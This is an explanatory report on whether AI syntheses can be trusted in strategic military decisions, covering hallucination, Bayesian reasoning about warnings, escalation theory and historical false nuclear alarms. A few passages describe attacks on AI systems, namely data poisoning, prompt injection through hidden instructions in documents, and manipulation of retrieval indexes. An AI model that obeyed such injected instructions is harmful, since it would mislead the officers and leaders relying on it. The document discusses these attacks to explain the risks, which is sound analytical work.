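# Reliability, cyber-security and protection from misinformation as conditions for using AI in strategic decisions

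## What military planners would be relying on

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use large language models to search, merge and summarize reports. A large language model (model, for short) is an AI system that learns from very large amounts of text to answer questions and write prose. An AI synthesis is a summary, assessment or set of options that a model produces by merging many reports. Most military uses so far are decision-support systems, which inform or recommend while a person makes the decision. Some of their output can reach national leaders or senior commanders making strategic decisions, which are decisions about whether, when and how far to use force. A false belief at that level can lead to escalation, a step that raises the level of force or threat in a conflict.

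Planners could sensibly rely on such a synthesis only if three conditions held. The system would have to be reliable, both in how often it is right and in how consistently it gives the same answer when nothing relevant has changed. It would need cyber-security, so that nobody could tamper with the model, the files or the machines around them. The reports fed into it would need information integrity, which means confirming that they are authentic and unaltered and also checking whether they are true, since a genuine cable from a real informant can still be wrong.

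### How far adoption has gone

The most complete public figures come from the United States. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal through which service members, civilian staff and contractors can use commercial models. It began with Google's Gemini, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were added at the end of August 2026. *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (CDO Magazine, 2026) reported 1.3 million users in May, and DefenseScoop (2026) reported 1.5 million in June. By late September, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the service, about 500,000 of them almost every day, according to a defence official quoted in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026). A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher official figure,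 which is hard to reconcile with the total of 1.7 million.

Neither number is good evidence of how AI is used in decisions on war and peace. The portal's stated purpose includes back-office work, and in September it ran on a network for controlled but unclassified information, though the official told Harper that the secret and top-secret networks would get the same class of models. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) uses AI in work closer to such decisions. Its deputy director said in April 2026 that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, and that AI "coworkers" would help analysts draft key judgments, according to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026).

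Much less is public about leaders' own use of AI. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told local media in 2025 that he turns to ChatGPT for a "second opinion" (Min, 2025, *Sweden’s prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?*). Major General Hank Taylor, the top US Army officer in Korea, has said he uses a chatbot to predict logistical shortfalls and make personal decisions. Small Wars Journal's *AI is Not a Replacement for Your Staff. Or Your Therapist* (2026) criticises this habit. The most serious claim comes from press reports that President Trump spent hours with Grok in December 2025 and asked it how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro. Two members of Congress wrote to Trump about these reports in October 2026, but their letter does not confirm them (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations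 questioned by House duo*).

Records may not settle such questions later. US agencies must keep AI output that they rely on in making decisions, but, as Wilkinson notes, they judge for themselves which uses count as reliance. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* finds that what counts as "official use" by politicians is similarly unclear.

### How a model writes, and why it can be fluently wrong

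A model is a very large set of numbers. Developers arrive at those numbers by training: they run text through the system and adjust the numbers so that the word that really came next gets a higher probability. To write an answer, the software calculates a probability for every possible next word or word-fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. For a prompt x, the probability of a whole answer w₁, w₂, … wₙ is therefore

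P(w₁ | x) × P(w₂ | x, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | x, w₁, … wₙ₋₁).

No term in that product measures whether a statement is true. True statements often score well, because the training text contains many of them and because developers add later rounds of training that reward correct answers. But when the training text barely covers a detail, such as the number of launchers at an obscure garrison, a plausible number may score about as well as the right one, and the sentence around it will read just as smoothly. Researchers call this kind of plausible error a hallucination.

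The way developers grade answers can make this worse. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a one-in-five chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Training towards a high score therefore favours guessing. If each wrong answer instead loses c points, guessing scores better on average only when the chance of being right exceeds c/(1+c), which is 75% when c is 3. Someone deciding whether to put bombers on alert would want a stiff penalty. They would also want calibration, a match between stated or felt confidence and how often the answer is right. Good prose is not evidence of calibration. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns commanders that language models can present incorrect information confidently and fabricate justifications for it.

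Many systems also pick each word partly by chance, so the same question can produce different answers. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) questioned Microsoft's Copilot assistant about military uses and then tried it on a handbook and a mission report. It summarised both well, but when they repeated one conversation on another day, its list of suggestions had changed for no apparent reason. They considered this inconsistency a major concern for any military application.

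That Copilot system ran on a model that newer ones have long since surpassed. Newer models are far more capable, but the improvement is uneven. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, draws on measurements by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. In 2023, models had an even chance of completing tasks that take a human expert four minutes; now they have the same chance on tasks that take more than 16 hours. Yet Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task on all six attempts and failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Planners who see a system succeed at a very hard task still cannot predict from that which easy tasks it will fail.

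### One report, from the informant to the leader

In a hypothetical crisis between two states, an informant near a garrison tells his handler that eight missile launchers drove out overnight, perhaps for the annual autumn exercise.

AI may already be in use at this stage. Aspen Institute (2024) describes the CIA using it to sort, transcribe and translate what the agency collects. A translation error can drop the word "perhaps". An intruder in the handler's phone can rewrite the message before it leaves the country. The informant may be lying, or the launchers may be decoys. False information can also come from one's own side. Gallitelli (2025) recalls in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* that American units in Vietnam inflated their counts of enemy dead to please superiors, and that the Pentagon used those counts in its measures of progress.

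The report then goes into a database with a date and a source label. A clerk can mistype the date. Duplication is a worse honest error. It happens when an allied service has spoken to the same informant and passes on his story under its own reference number, so the database holds two reports of what one man said he saw. An intruder with permission to edit files can change eight launchers to eighty, or delete the line about the exercise. A forgery can also arrive by the normal route, without an intruder. The main defence at this point is provenance, a verifiable record of where a piece of information came from and who has changed it. Good provenance would expose the edit and the duplicate, but not the informant's lie.

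When an officer then asks a question, the system has to find the relevant files. The usual technique is retrieval-augmented generation. Software splits the stored documents into passages and converts each into a long list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. It converts the question in the same way and adds the few passages with the closest lists to the prompt. The model then writes its answer from those passages, ideally with references that the officer can open. GenAI.mil offers this for documents that users upload, along with web search, according to CDO Magazine. The CDAO, the Pentagon's digital and AI office, has also moved its search tool for defence policy documents into the portal.

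Retrieval supplies facts that were not in the model's training data and makes checking possible. However, it ranks passages by similarity, not by truth or importance. If the informant writes the next day, "I was mistaken, those were fuel lorries," the correction may rank eleventh in a system that passes on only ten passages, because it does not contain the words "missiles" or "launchers". An intruder can also keep a passage from the model by altering the search index. An adversary with no access to the system can publish web pages in the wording that an anxious staff is likely to search for.

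Then the model writes, "Two sources report that missile launchers are dispersing." Every word has some basis in the files, but the sentence is badly misleading because it drops "perhaps for the exercise" and counts one man as two sources. Independent confirmation requires a second report that does not share a source, sensor or model with the first, and there was none. Deliberate interference can take two forms at this link. Data poisoning puts corrupted material in the training data so that the model later misbehaves. Fortune (2024) reported that the White House was already worried about infiltrated and poisoned models. Prompt injection takes less effort. Someone hides instructions in a document, and the model follows them instead of its user's. If the files contain a competent forgery, even a flawless model will accurately summarize its false claims.

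The staff officer is the person best placed to catch these problems. The CIA's technology chief told Fortune (2024) that the agency used language models mainly for summarising, and that analysts must still be able to explain, with full certainty, the data they cite. That takes time, which officers lack in a crisis. The officer may show automation bias, which means following a machine's wrong advice despite having evidence against it. Experimenters have studied this tendency in many settings. The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. A high false-alarm rate (how often a system reports a threat when there is none) makes this more likely. An intruder may also control the officer's screen, and a rumour on social media may seem to confirm the summary. Governments' pledges of human control depend heavily on this one person opening the original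 files. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) says that in spring 2026 US military planning was set off by a false report, prepared with AI, that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

At the end of the chain, the leader hears a sentence or two. In the CIA's *The Langley Files*, a former presidential briefer stresses clear judgments and good timing, and recalls the embarrassment of briefing a president who has already decided. The need for clarity means that a caveat that survived every earlier step can be dropped in the briefing. A leader who puts the question directly to a chatbot bypasses the briefer and exposes a personal account or device to intruders. In *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, Yarhi-Milo (2026) also warns that AI will repeat leaders' own assumptions to them with the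 authority of objective analysis. A convincing fake that the leader saw on television that morning could likewise enter the conversation as a premise in the question.

### Counting launchers and guessing intentions

Public debate about military AI has mostly concerned targeting, the choice of a particular thing or person to strike, with software such as the US military's Maven Smart System. The World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?* distinguishes this use from strategic decision-making, and the distinction is sound because targeting is easier to evaluate. Targeting errors can kill many people, but analysts can often find out afterwards whether an object was a launcher, for example, and score the system over many cases. Strategic decisions, such as whether to strike first, are rare and made under circumstances that do not repeat, and nobody learns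 what the other choice would have brought.

Predicting what an opponent will do is likewise harder than describing the present. CSET contrasts predictions based on physical laws, such as the path of a missile, with harder predictions about people, for which analysts lack both accurate models and directly observable data. No system can fully remove the uncertainty about what an enemy will do, and records of combat are scarce and skewed by deception. Gallitelli adds that forecasts of an adversary's actions are based on its past behaviour, so they cannot show when it will act unconventionally. His examples are Germany's mobile offensives from 1939 and Ukraine's resistance in February 2022.

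A summary can easily blur description and prediction. "The launchers have left" describes what happened, "the launchers are dispersing" hints at a purpose, and "the enemy is preparing to strike" predicts what people will do. A model can move from the first wording to the last without any new evidence, and a tired reader may not notice.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a user's attitude to a system, and trustworthiness is whether the system deserves that trust. Reliance means acting on the system's output, whether or not the user trusts it. Surveys of officers' trust therefore cannot show whether a system works, or even whether those officers would use it under pressure.

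The US strikes on Iran in 2026 show the difference between reliance, trust and trustworthiness. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulation. Hours before the strikes, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude after a dispute with Anthropic, but the model was so deeply embedded in the Pentagon's systems that removing it would take months. The government therefore kept relying on Claude after it had stopped trusting the supplier. These events don't show whether Claude was trustworthy, which depends on whether its assessments were any good.

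### Why one failure is enough

All three conditions are necessary, because strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. A reliable model on a secure network will still accurately summarise a forged cable. If an intruder has changed the model's instructions, authentic cables are no help, and the model's test results no longer describe the system in use. Even with perfect files and security, a model that leaves out the word "perhaps" will misinform the president.

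If each of the three conditions held in 95 cases out of 100, and their failures were independent, all three would hold together in about 86 (0.95³ ≈ 0.857). The figure would probably be lower in a crisis, because an adversary who has found a way into the system or prepared a forgery will save it for when it matters most.

Staffs without AI also lose caveats and count one source twice, and people passed on the flawed Vietnam body counts. But a human staff's mistakes tend to differ from desk to desk, which gives someone a chance to notice that two accounts disagree. If one model translates the cable, summarises the file and then checks the summary, it can miss the same thing at every step, and the agreement between the steps will look like confirmation.

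## Theory: when an AI assessment justifies action

A leader's existing picture of the enemy affects how they interpret an AI synthesis. *Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis, 1968) draws on psychology and diplomatic history to argue that decision-makers fit incoming information into theories they already hold, especially when the information is ambiguous and they are confident in the theory. In one experiment Jervis cites, people shown playing cards with the colours swapped, such as red spades, took longer to recognise them than normal cards and sometimes mistook them for normal cards at first.

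Jervis thought this was sometimes rational. Nobody can interpret a fact without some theory, and it would be unwise to revise a well-supported theory after every odd report. Winston Churchill, like Neville Chamberlain, fitted each Nazi action into his own beliefs about Hitler, but Churchill's beliefs happened to be right. Still, Jervis judged that leaders err more often by clinging to a view than by giving it up too easily.

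He also warned that evidence which fits one theory may fit another equally well. In 1940 the British and Norwegians detected German ships moving towards Norway. They expected the ships to break out into the Atlantic and took their initial course as confirmation, but that course also fit an invasion of Norway, which followed.

Jervis argued that people explain away contradictory information more easily when it arrives bit by bit, because each piece looks too small to matter. An AI synthesis that put ten contradictory reports on one page would make them harder to dismiss, but if it gave only the most likely interpretation and left those reports out, the leader would not see them.

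### Three routes to escalation

Johnson (2026), in *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink*, expects AI to make these old failings worse. He uses "synthetic foresight" to mean machine-made simulations of an adversary's intentions and of how a crisis could unfold, and he describes three ways it could push a nuclear crisis towards war. His article is theoretical. Its two crisis scenarios are fiction, written with help from ChatGPT and other models, so they illustrate these three ways but are not evidence that any of them has happened.

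Intelligence officials have been reluctant to predict unlikely disasters because such predictions usually turn out wrong, but a model can produce them repeatedly. Johnson argues that if a model keeps simulating a Chinese nuclear response to US naval activity near Taiwan, planners may come to treat extreme responses as normal. He adds that models learn from writing about war that focuses on escalation, because crises that subside are harder to document.

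This follows only if planners who see a scenario often come to find it more likely or more acceptable, which Johnson does not establish. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) offers some related evidence about acceptability. It describes experiments in which 2,957 American adults read about an imaginary ground war with Iran and chose between fighting on and a nuclear strike. Later they saw two possible strikes side by side, one that would kill 100,000 civilians and one that would kill 2 million. The smaller strike can win over people who would otherwise reject it, because it now looks like the lesser evil. So a staff or a model that draws up the list of options can influence the choice without changing any facts. But the participants were members of the public answering an online survey, and no AI was involved. Imagining disaster can also help to prevent it. Jervis thought the US government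 might have been less surprised in 1941 if someone had been assigned to argue that Japan would attack Pearl Harbor.

Johnson's second route is misreading hostile intent with false certainty. After the US strikes on Iran in 2025, Iran retaliated against an American base in Qatar in a way that avoided casualties, and human analysts recognised the restraint. Johnson suggests that a model might simply have labelled the attack as aggression, but he reports no test in which one did. A model given the same history as the analysts might also have recognised the restraint.

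He also expects a precise percentage to silence doubters, but experimental evidence partly contradicts him. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments with national security professionals. Those given numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more inclined to gather further information. But when the professionals produced numerical estimates themselves, they became more overconfident, especially the poorer judges. The study did not test machine-generated numbers, to which people may defer more.

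A percentage can still mislead a reader who forgets what evidence it rests on. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, separate the probability that a judgement is true from the confidence with which analysts reach it. A 74% estimate may rest on years of observation or on two nights of satellite pictures. In Johnson's South Asian scenario, an Indian system displays "74 per cent" and "high confidence" about Pakistani convoys whose timing matches an annual exercise.

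The last route is a feedback loop. In Johnson's Taiwan scenario, an American system estimates an 82% chance of Chinese missile strikes, and US forces raise their alert level. A Chinese system classifies the alert as preparation for an American strike, so China mobilises its missile brigades. The American system counts the mobilisation as confirmation and raises its estimate to 95%.

Such loops existed before computers. Jervis described how hostility can spiral when one side fails to see that the other is acting out of fear. AI could speed up the spiral, particularly if both sides use it. It could also slow decisions down. Johnson cites a 2024 war game about Taiwan in which players delayed decisions to examine the reasoning behind AI recommendations. In a later paper, *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making* (2026), he argues that much would depend on the leader, because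 flexible leaders and doctrine-bound ones handle the same machine advice differently. All three routes are therefore possible, but none is inevitable. The jump from 82% to 95% also contains a mistake in reasoning, which can be shown with basic probability theory.

### How far a warning should move a belief

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. The figures below are illustrative and do not describe a real system.

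Suppose that on a given day there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an attack is under way. A warning system detects 99% of attacks but also gives a false alarm on 1% of days without one. If it gives a warning today, the probability of an attack is about 9%, not 99%, because attacks are so rare that false alarms outnumber correct warnings by about ten to one.

Counting days shows why that is wrong. In 100,000 such days there are 100 with an attack, and the system gives a warning on 99 of them. On the other 99,900 days nothing happens, but the system gives a warning on 999 of those as well. That makes 1,098 warnings, of which 99 are real, or about 9%. In symbols, with A for an attack and W for a warning:

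P(A | W) = P(W | A) × P(A) / [P(W | A) × P(A) + P(W | not A) × P(not A)]

= (0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09

The calculation is shorter with odds. The odds of an attack after the warning equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the warning is when there is an attack than when there is none. Here the ratio is 99% divided by 1%, or 99, so odds of 1 to 999 become 99 to 999, roughly 1 to 10.

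A second warning from an independent system with the same error rates multiplies the odds by 99 again, making them 9,801 to 999, and raises the chance of attack to about 91%. If the second warning instead comes from the same source as the first, as when the informant's story reached the database twice in the earlier example, it would appear whether or not the launchers were preparing to fire. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so the chance of attack stays at 9%.

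Even partial overlap between two systems' errors makes their agreement much weaker evidence. If the second system repeats the first one's false alarms one time in ten, instead of one time in a hundred, the probability that a warning from both is correct falls from 91% to about 50%. Militaries try to prevent this with "dual phenomenology", the requirement that two physically different kinds of sensor, such as an infrared satellite and a radar, confirm a missile launch. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) cautions that even two such sources may not be entirely independent, since analysts can bring the same unrecognised assumptions to both.

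AI can also hide the overlap. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, reviewed Chinese research on using machine learning to combine data from several sensors into one verdict on whether a missile is coming. Combining the data reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor and keeps the system working if a sensor fails. But officers who see only the combined verdict may be unable to trace it back to separate sensors, and so may not know whether they have a 9% warning or a 91% one. Richter and Tom could not establish what rules China actually applies before a launch.

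### Expectations count as evidence only once

The expectations Jervis describes are the starting probability in the formula. A leader who begins the day believing that the chance of attack is 1 in 20, rather than 1 in 1,000, should raise it to about 84% after the same single warning. Two leaders can therefore read the same warning, reason correctly and reach very different conclusions. The 1 in 1,000 figure is high, since it implies an attack about every three years, and it suits a tense period better than ordinary peacetime.

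A higher starting figure is reasonable in a crisis, but it makes it possible to count the same evidence twice. According to the appendix to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013), the North American warning command, NORAD, in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radar and strategic intelligence. Positive signs from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment of attack, so a tense political situation plus one false alarm from a sensor could have looked like two confirmations. During a crisis, NORAD would also treat the loss of a sensor as a sign of attack if it presumed sabotage.

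A language model could repeat that error less visibly. Suppose the informant's report is the basis for both its morning briefing that war is now likely and its evening warning that launchers are moving. A leader who relies on both would be using the same report to raise the starting probability of war and then to multiply it.

The same arithmetic applies to Johnson's Taiwan scenario. Suppose that after an American alert, a China planning to strike would mobilise its missile brigades 95% of the time, and a frightened China with no such plan would do so 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.06, so mobilisation should raise the estimated probability that China is planning to strike from 82% to 83%. To justify an estimate of 95%, mobilisation would have to be about four times as likely if China were planning to strike as if it were only frightened. The feedback loop depends on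 the system ignoring how its own side's alert would affect the other side. Planners could test a system for that error before any crisis.

### How sure is sure enough

A probability alone does not tell anyone what to do. Let p be the chance that the attack is real. Let B be what action saves if the attack is real, compared with holding back, and let C be what action costs if there is no attack. Acting is the better choice on average when the expected saving exceeds the expected cost:

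p × B > (1 − p) × C

Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (B + C) > C, and therefore

p > C / (B + C)

If a wrongful strike would do 20 times as much harm as a rightful one would prevent, so that C = 20B, the threshold is 20/21, or about 95%. The single warning falls far short of that, and two independent warnings also fall short, at 91%. A third independent warning would raise the chance to 99.9%.

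The formula comes from medicine, where Pauker and Kassirer proposed it in the 1970s for deciding when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Few doctors have adopted it. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, attribute this mainly to the need to put a number on every harm, which a president would find just as hard. They suggest starting from the probability and working out how the harms would have to compare for action to be justified. At a probability of 9%, a strike makes sense only if a justified strike would prevent at least ten times as much harm as a mistaken one would cause. A leader can debate whether that is true without assigning a dollar value to the outcomes of a war.

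A warning too weak to justify a strike can still justify a precaution. If the burden of a precaution, such as moving aircraft to safer airfields, is one-twentieth of the loss it might prevent, the threshold is about 5%, so one warning at 9% is enough. Jervis made a similar point. He believed that leaders tend to see other states as more hostile than they are, but that correcting this tendency might not serve their interests, because wrongly trusting an enemy can do more harm than wrongly suspecting a friend.

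The simple formula covers only action and inaction, but in a crisis a leader can often wait for more information. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models this choice for an intelligence analyst, who must weigh the value of further signals against the time leaders need to respond.

The formula also assumes that the probability and the stakes are independent, as Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) point out for medicine in *The threshold model revisited*. Raising an alert can make an attack more likely, whereas treating a patient for an infection does not make it more likely that the patient had it. Suppose an attack would cause a loss of 100 units, an alert would reduce that loss to 80, and a needless alert would cause a loss of 1. At a 9% chance of attack, the expected loss is 9 without the alert and about 8.1 with it, so the alert is worthwhile. If the alert frightens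 the other side enough to raise the chance to 11%, the expected loss with the alert becomes about 9.7, which is worse than the 9 expected without it. This is the strongest version of Johnson's argument about feedback, and it holds even when the machine makes no error.

### Where reliability, security and integrity enter the sum

Reliability sets the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, and for rare events the false-alarm rate matters far more. A supplier who advertises only the detection rate therefore leaves out the more important number. Raising detection from 99% to 100% leaves the probability that a single warning is correct at about 9%, while halving the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.5% raises it to about 17%.

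Neither rate is easy to establish for a strategic attack. There are almost no real attacks to test on, and Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key challenge. If a crisis raised false alarms from 1% to 3% of quiet days, the probability of an attack after one warning would be about 3%. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* warns that figures drawn from so little evidence may be "fuzzy". If the false-alarm rate is known only to lie between 0.2% and 5%, the probability after a single warning could be anywhere from 33% down to 2%. With a language model, someone also has to define what counts as a warning, such as whether "the launchers are dispersing" is one, before counting how often the model writes it on quiet days.

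Information integrity determines how many false warnings an adversary can add. Suppose a hostile state can plant a convincing false report on 5% of quiet days. Over the 100,000 days, that adds 4,995 false warnings to the 999 accidental ones, and the chance that a single warning is real falls to about 1.6%. The adversary also gains because, as War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* notes, operators who have been fooled by deliberate false alarms will be reluctant to report a real emergency.

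Cyber-security protects the independence of the warning channels and the reassurance a leader can take from a day without a warning. An intruder who can forge warnings in two supposedly separate systems on the same 5% of days reduces the chance that a double warning is real from 91% to about 2%. With 99% detection, the chance of attack on a day without a warning falls to about 1 in 100,000. If an intruder is secretly blocking half of the real warnings, the screen looks the same but the true chance is about 1 in 2,000.

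### Enemy intent and the argument for "fit"

All of this assumes that a system has error rates to put into the formula. Pfaff (2026) argues in *From Reliability to Fit* that for many military questions it does not. Pfaff, who works at the US Army War College, accepts reliability as a standard for identifying enemy vehicles but not for predicting enemy intent, which people may still dispute after the event. A failed plan may have been the best one available, and a successful one may have worked only by coincidence. Pfaff uses the economists John Kay and Mervyn King's distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which do not.

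For mysteries, he would judge the whole team of people and machines by how well it fits the situation. The team should notice the relevant facts, present them clearly, produce plausible explanations that suit the context, and revise those explanations when events turn out differently. Commanders would check all this in every round of decisions and look for signs that the team's understanding was becoming less accurate.

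Pfaff also draws on the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable. People who watch a system succeed day after day stop paying attention and their own skills decay, while a system that fails more often keeps them alert.

Some invented numbers show when this holds. If a system is wrong in 1% of cases and its bored operators catch only a tenth of the errors, 0.9% of cases go wrong. If a worse system is wrong in 5% of cases but its operators catch nine-tenths of the errors, only 0.5% go wrong, so the worse system is safer once its operators are included. But if the better system's error rate falls to 0.1%, it is safer even if its operators catch nothing. The danger is therefore greatest when a system is reliable enough that people stop checking it carefully but not reliable enough to work without them. *Algorithmic Decision-Making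 and the Control Problem*, by Zerilli and colleagues, reaches the compatible conclusion that, with limited exceptions, high-stakes decisions should not use such tools unless the tools are significantly "better than human" at the task.

Pfaff is right that a model's test score cannot show whether a staff will use the model well. But judging how well a team "fits" a crisis does not replace measurement, because noticing relevant facts accurately is a matter of reliability. The claim that a team fits also needs evidence, or a staff could declare itself fit just because it is confident.

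Although nobody can look inside a foreign leader's mind, assessments of enemy intent can also be tested through predictions that will turn out true or false, such as "Pakistan will move warheads to its missile units within 72 hours". Jervis similarly urged decision-makers to state in advance what evidence would count for and against their theories. Researchers have scored many such predictions, and *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker et al., 2017) analysed 888,328 geopolitical forecasts. A common scoring method squares the gap between the forecast and what happened, so a forecast of 80% receives a penalty of 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it does not. A single forecast proves little, but hundreds can show whether a forecaster, human or machine, is well calibrated.

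Human judgement also responds to this treatment. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested 1,894 national security officials on how they assess uncertainty and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. He also concedes part of Pfaff's case by noting that the line between success and failure in national security is often subjective. Planners could still test a whole team by planting a duplicated source in a crisis file, giving the team that file with and without the model, and counting how often anyone notices.

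Pfaff's argument, which he illustrates with predators that need to catch only enough prey to survive, suits a headquarters that makes many decisions and can learn from the bad ones. It applies less well to a government deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons, which may not survive its first mistake. The government's team has to learn from exercises, where the feedback is artificial.

### Using models to explore

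In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, Leo Keay defends using AI to map the paths a crisis could take and find where escalation tends to run out of control, which does not depend on prediction. His work builds on research at King's College London that pitted AI models against one another in simulated nuclear crises. He supplies a model with military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from war games, makes it weigh escalation against restraint, and runs the same crisis hundreds of times under varying conditions. Nuclear strategy rests on a handful of historical crises, theoretical models and small war games, so he thinks refusing to use AI would also be a risk.

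This is a good answer to Jervis's problem. A leader with one theory of the enemy needs to see others, and a model can produce them easily, without the career risk a human adviser might face. It could play the devil's advocate that Jervis recommended, though he thought people who really believed the unpopular view would argue it better.

Hundreds of runs of such a simulation provide weaker evidence than their number suggests, because runs of the same model are not independent. If nuclear weapons are used in 30% of runs, that figure reflects the model and the material Keay gave it, and is little guide to how often real leaders would use them. Keay reports that human tabletop exercises and his own analysis supported the model's findings about when nuclear use becomes plausible. But he had drawn on tabletop exercises and war games in designing the simulations, so the agreement is not fully independent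 confirmation.

An unlikely scenario may be good enough for exploration. If it prompts planning staff to check a hotline or question an assumption in peacetime, being wrong wastes only a few hours of work, so the threshold for taking it seriously is very low. If a president receives the same scenario during a crisis with a percentage attached, it becomes a forecast, and a 95% threshold may apply.

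## Case reports: warning systems and targeting software in real use, 1979 to 2026

In 1979, 1980 and 1983, missile-warning computers reported nuclear attacks that were not happening, and the officers who ran them had to judge the warnings. None of these systems used AI in today's sense, but each sat between the sensors and the people who brief a leader, as an AI synthesis would now. Two later cases, a US warship's destruction of an airliner in 1988 and the US strike on an Iranian school in 2026, concern the choice of a single target. In both, the system already held some of the correct information.

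### A test scenario on live screens, November 1979

On the morning of 9 November 1979, a large Soviet missile attack on the United States appeared on screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. The General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, reported in *NORAD's Missile Warning System: What Went Wrong?* (1981) that data from a test scenario had got into the live warning computer. The attack looked realistic because the scenario was designed to simulate a real one.

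The false warning lasted about six minutes. Duty officers contacted the satellite and radar sites directly and learned that none of them had detected a launch. Scott Sagan's history of nuclear accidents, *The Limits of Safety* (1993), reports that fighters had taken off by then, as had the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. NORAD later built a separate centre for testing software, to keep test data away from live warnings.

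The officers' check worked because the false data had entered the system after the sensors. If it had entered at the sensor sites, officers calling those sites would have been given the same false data. A comparable accident with a language model would be an old exercise report left among the files it searches. An officer could catch that by opening the file, if the summary cited it.

### A failing chip, June 1980

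At about 2:30 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, SAC's screens showed two missiles coming from submarines. Seconds later they showed more, then none, and then missiles launched from land. The Pentagon's screens showed different numbers. SAC told bomber crews to start their engines, but NORAD's sensors had detected nothing, and the officers concluded that the alarm was false. The false alarm recurred on 6 June, while engineers were running the system in the same configuration to try to catch the fault.

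A failing chip that cost 46 cents caused the false warning. NORAD's computer constantly sent out messages to show that the line was working. They had the format of a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos, and the messages had no error-checking code to let the receiving computers detect a changed digit.

The fault was easier to recognise because it was erratic. The reported missiles disappeared and reappeared, and their number differed between Nebraska and Washington, which would not happen with real missiles. Software that merged the two feeds into one summary could have hidden these inconsistencies.

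The false count may still have nearly reached the president. In his memoir *From the Shadows* (1996), Robert Gates, a former CIA director, recounts that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, received a telephone call at three in the morning saying that Soviet missiles were on their way. In a second call, he was told there were 2,200. Brzezinski was about to ring Carter, who would have had between three and seven minutes to decide on retaliation, when he learned in a third call that the other warning systems showed nothing. Gates had the story second-hand, and its date is uncertain, though the hour fits June 1980 better than the 1979 alarm, which came during morning working hours in Washington.

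Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the alarms for the Senate Armed Services Committee. In October 1980 they reported that, in the 18 months to June 1980, the system had produced 3,703 alarms that officers dismissed as routine and another 147, nearly two a week, that they had to evaluate as possible attacks. If the 147 fell on different days, there was one on 27% of days, far more than the 1% in the worked example above. Even if a real attack were certain to set off such an alarm, the alarm would multiply the odds of attack by less than four, raising a 1 in 1,000 chance to under 0.4%. The officers' habit of disbelieving the first warning was therefore sound. Comparable counts are rare in this field, and none is public for any AI system that prepares assessments for national leaders.

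### Five missiles over Serpukhov-15, September 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, the system's command centre south of Moscow. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable, but Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

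Petrov had only minutes and little to check the warning against. Specialists watching the satellite's optical picture saw no missile exhaust, but the launch area lay on the line between day and night, which made a plume hard to see. Soviet ground radars could confirm an attack only after the missiles had risen above the horizon, many minutes later. Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he knew that the system was new and had entered service in a hurry. In later interviews he put his confidence at about 50-50. Soviet investigators eventually blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds, at an angle that occurs around the autumn equinox.

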